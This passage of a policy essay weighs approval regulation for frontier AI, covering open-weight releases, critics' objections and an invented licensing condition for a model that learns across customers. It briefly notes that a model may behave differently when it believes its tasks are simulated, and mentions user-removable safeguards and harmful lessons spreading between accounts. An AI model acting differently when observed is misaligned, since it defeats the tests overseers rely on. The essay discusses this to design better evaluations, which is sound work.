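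Much of this fails if a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model, change it and run it privately. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover a poisonous medicine, and they retrieved the 234 gallons that remained. The recall was difficult but possible because the supply was finite. Nobody can count or collect the copies of a published model, and an order to correct them would fix only the copies of users who chose to obey it.

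The regulator would have to deal with the main hazards of such a model before publication. *Certified Safe* says that in this case evaluators should consider training the model further to bring out dangerous abilities, because users could do the same. A safeguard that users can remove should count for little in these tests. The regulator could also require a period of use on the developer's own computers before publication, which would give some service experience while the model could still be withdrawn.

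Publishing a model's weights also has safety benefits, because outside researchers can then study the model in detail. Much of what the public knows about large models comes from open research. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could make it harder for users to expose harms. A regulator should therefore have evidence of a serious hazard before it blocks the release of weights, especially if models with similar abilities are already public.

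### The sceptics' arguments

Some critics doubt that approval regulation suits AI at all. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's power, and his co-author Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI* that approval works in "the world of large samples and well-defined risks", to which AI does not belong (quoted in *Certified Safe*). AI regulators have nothing like the century of data on how medicines harm people that drug regulators can draw on.

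*Certified Safe* replies that a regulator may not need precise probabilities, and that tests in a protected environment could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic's records show that large samples are now available, which answers part of the sceptics' objection. The incidents of 2026 support the other part, because the risks are still poorly defined. Anthropic had the evidence of its earliest incidents for about three months before another company's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

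Carpenter and Ezell also raise the "Lucretius problem", in which a regulator assumes that future harms will be no worse than those it has already seen. This criticism applies to aviation's general rules, many of which were written after accidents. It applies less to special conditions, because the FAA writes them before the new feature enters service. Still, the FAA relied on experience with mobile phones and electric vehicles when it wrote the conditions for the 787's batteries. A regulator would more easily miss an AI hazard that had no precedent in any field.

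Another objection is that there could be too many companies to manage. *Certified Safe* answers that few can afford to train a frontier model, which may cost $1 billion by 2027. But it also cites a forecast that the cost of matching a model at its computing threshold will fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. There may still be few leading developers, while many others reproduce what the leaders could do a few years earlier. Individual conditions could then work for the newest models, but older capabilities would need general rules and better defences outside the AI industry.

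Guha and colleagues think the cost of a licence could reduce competition. They cite a median of $1.141 billion to bring a new medicine to market, though this includes research and development as well as the cost of meeting the regulator's requirements. *Certified Safe* treats this as a minor problem because its threshold would exempt small projects. This is reasonable while the threshold is high, but if the regulator lowered it to cover cheaper but equally capable models, smaller companies would have to bear the cost.

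Developers may also move abroad or release models without permission. Carpenter and Ezell argue that requiring approval can discourage this. Drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that must approve the next one. A frontier developer is in a similar position because competitors soon overtake its models, though this incentive does little to restrain a company that never intends to apply for approval.

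Guha and colleagues suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision before a full licensing system exists. The evidence supports this better than choosing now between full certification and no regulation. A pilot could show whether officials and developers can write a condition, agree on a test and get the same result from it. The pilot's test environments would need stronger isolation than some that developers used in 2026.

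### Illustration: a model that learns from its customers

The following special condition is an invented example. Suppose a regulator's general standards for frontier models assume that a model stays the same after approval. A developer then applies to release a model that retains what it learns from each customer's tasks and applies it to other customers' tasks. An accounting firm might teach it a faster way to check invoices, and a hospital could benefit the next day.

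The last column shows whether regulators and developers agree on how to measure each item. "None" means they have no agreed measure today.

| Part | Draft text | Agreed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | After release, the model retains what it learns from customers' tasks and uses it in tasks for other customers. | Not needed |
| Gap in the rules | The general standards require tests of a fixed model. They do not cover changes that result from use. | Not needed |
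| Safety objective | Learning must not make the model more dangerous than the approved version. | **None** |
| Requirement 1 | The model must not reveal one customer's confidential information to another. | Partial: testers can count leaks, but there is no agreed limit |
| Requirement 2 | A harmful lesson from one customer's tasks must not cause harmful behaviour in another's. | **None** |
| Requirement 3 | Learning must not raise dangerous capabilities above the limits in the certification basis. | **None** |
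| Requirement 4 | The developer must be able to stop all learning and restore an approved version within one hour. | Yes: time taken |
| Compliance with 1 | Plant invented secrets in some accounts, then make 30,000 independent attempts to extract them through others, without success. | Partial: testers can count successes, but there is no agreed set of attempts |
| Compliance with 2 | Teach the model a harmful lesson through one account, using the most effective known method, and test its behaviour in the others. | **None** |
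| Compliance with 3 | Give the model six months' worth of simulated tasks, then repeat the capability tests. | **None** |
| Compliance with 4 | Carry out an unannounced drill while the regulator watches. | Yes: time taken |
| Continuing duty 1 | Save the model's state every day and record which state each customer used. | Yes: inspection of records |
| Continuing duty 2 | Repeat the tests for requirements 1–3 every month, and stop learning if the model fails. | **None** for 2 and 3 |
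| Continuing duty 3 | Report any harmful lesson that spreads between customers within 72 hours of finding it. | Partial: the deadline is clear, but "harmful lesson" is not |

The test for requirement 2 applies the main lesson of the 787's batteries. Testers assume that one account will fail and check whether the damage spreads, without requiring proof that no customer could ever teach the model something harmful. They would still have to decide which harmful behaviors to teach it. A bad habit that makes most tasks faster could spread unnoticed, even though a crude instruction to steal passwords might be easy to contain.

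The test for requirement 1 shows how much an unsettled limit matters. If none of the 30,000 attempts succeeds, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about one in 10,000. A service that faced a million similar attempts a day could still leak information up to about 100 times a day. The regulator would have to decide whether to require a larger test, limit the number of attempts customers can make, or keep confidential material out of the shared memory.

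The design of the memory also affects what the developer can prove. If the model keeps its lessons as written notes outside its weights, inspectors can read them and the developer can delete any that came from a particular customer. If the model changes its own weights, nobody can reliably trace a change in behaviour to one customer's tasks. A regulator could offer a simpler set of tests to applicants that use written notes, but it would still have to check how the model uses them.

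In the simulated tasks for requirement 3, the model may behave differently if it thinks the customers are not real, a weakness that Anthropic's incidents exposed. The developer could reduce this problem by first releasing the feature to a small group of customers who agree to close monitoring. Their tasks would provide real experience, but only for the kinds of work they did.

With so many measures missing, the regulator could not conclude that the model complied. It could still approve the model with shared learning switched off, so that each customer's information stayed in that customer's account. The developer could sell the product while it worked on the missing tests, and apply to switch the feature on once it had results the regulator could check.
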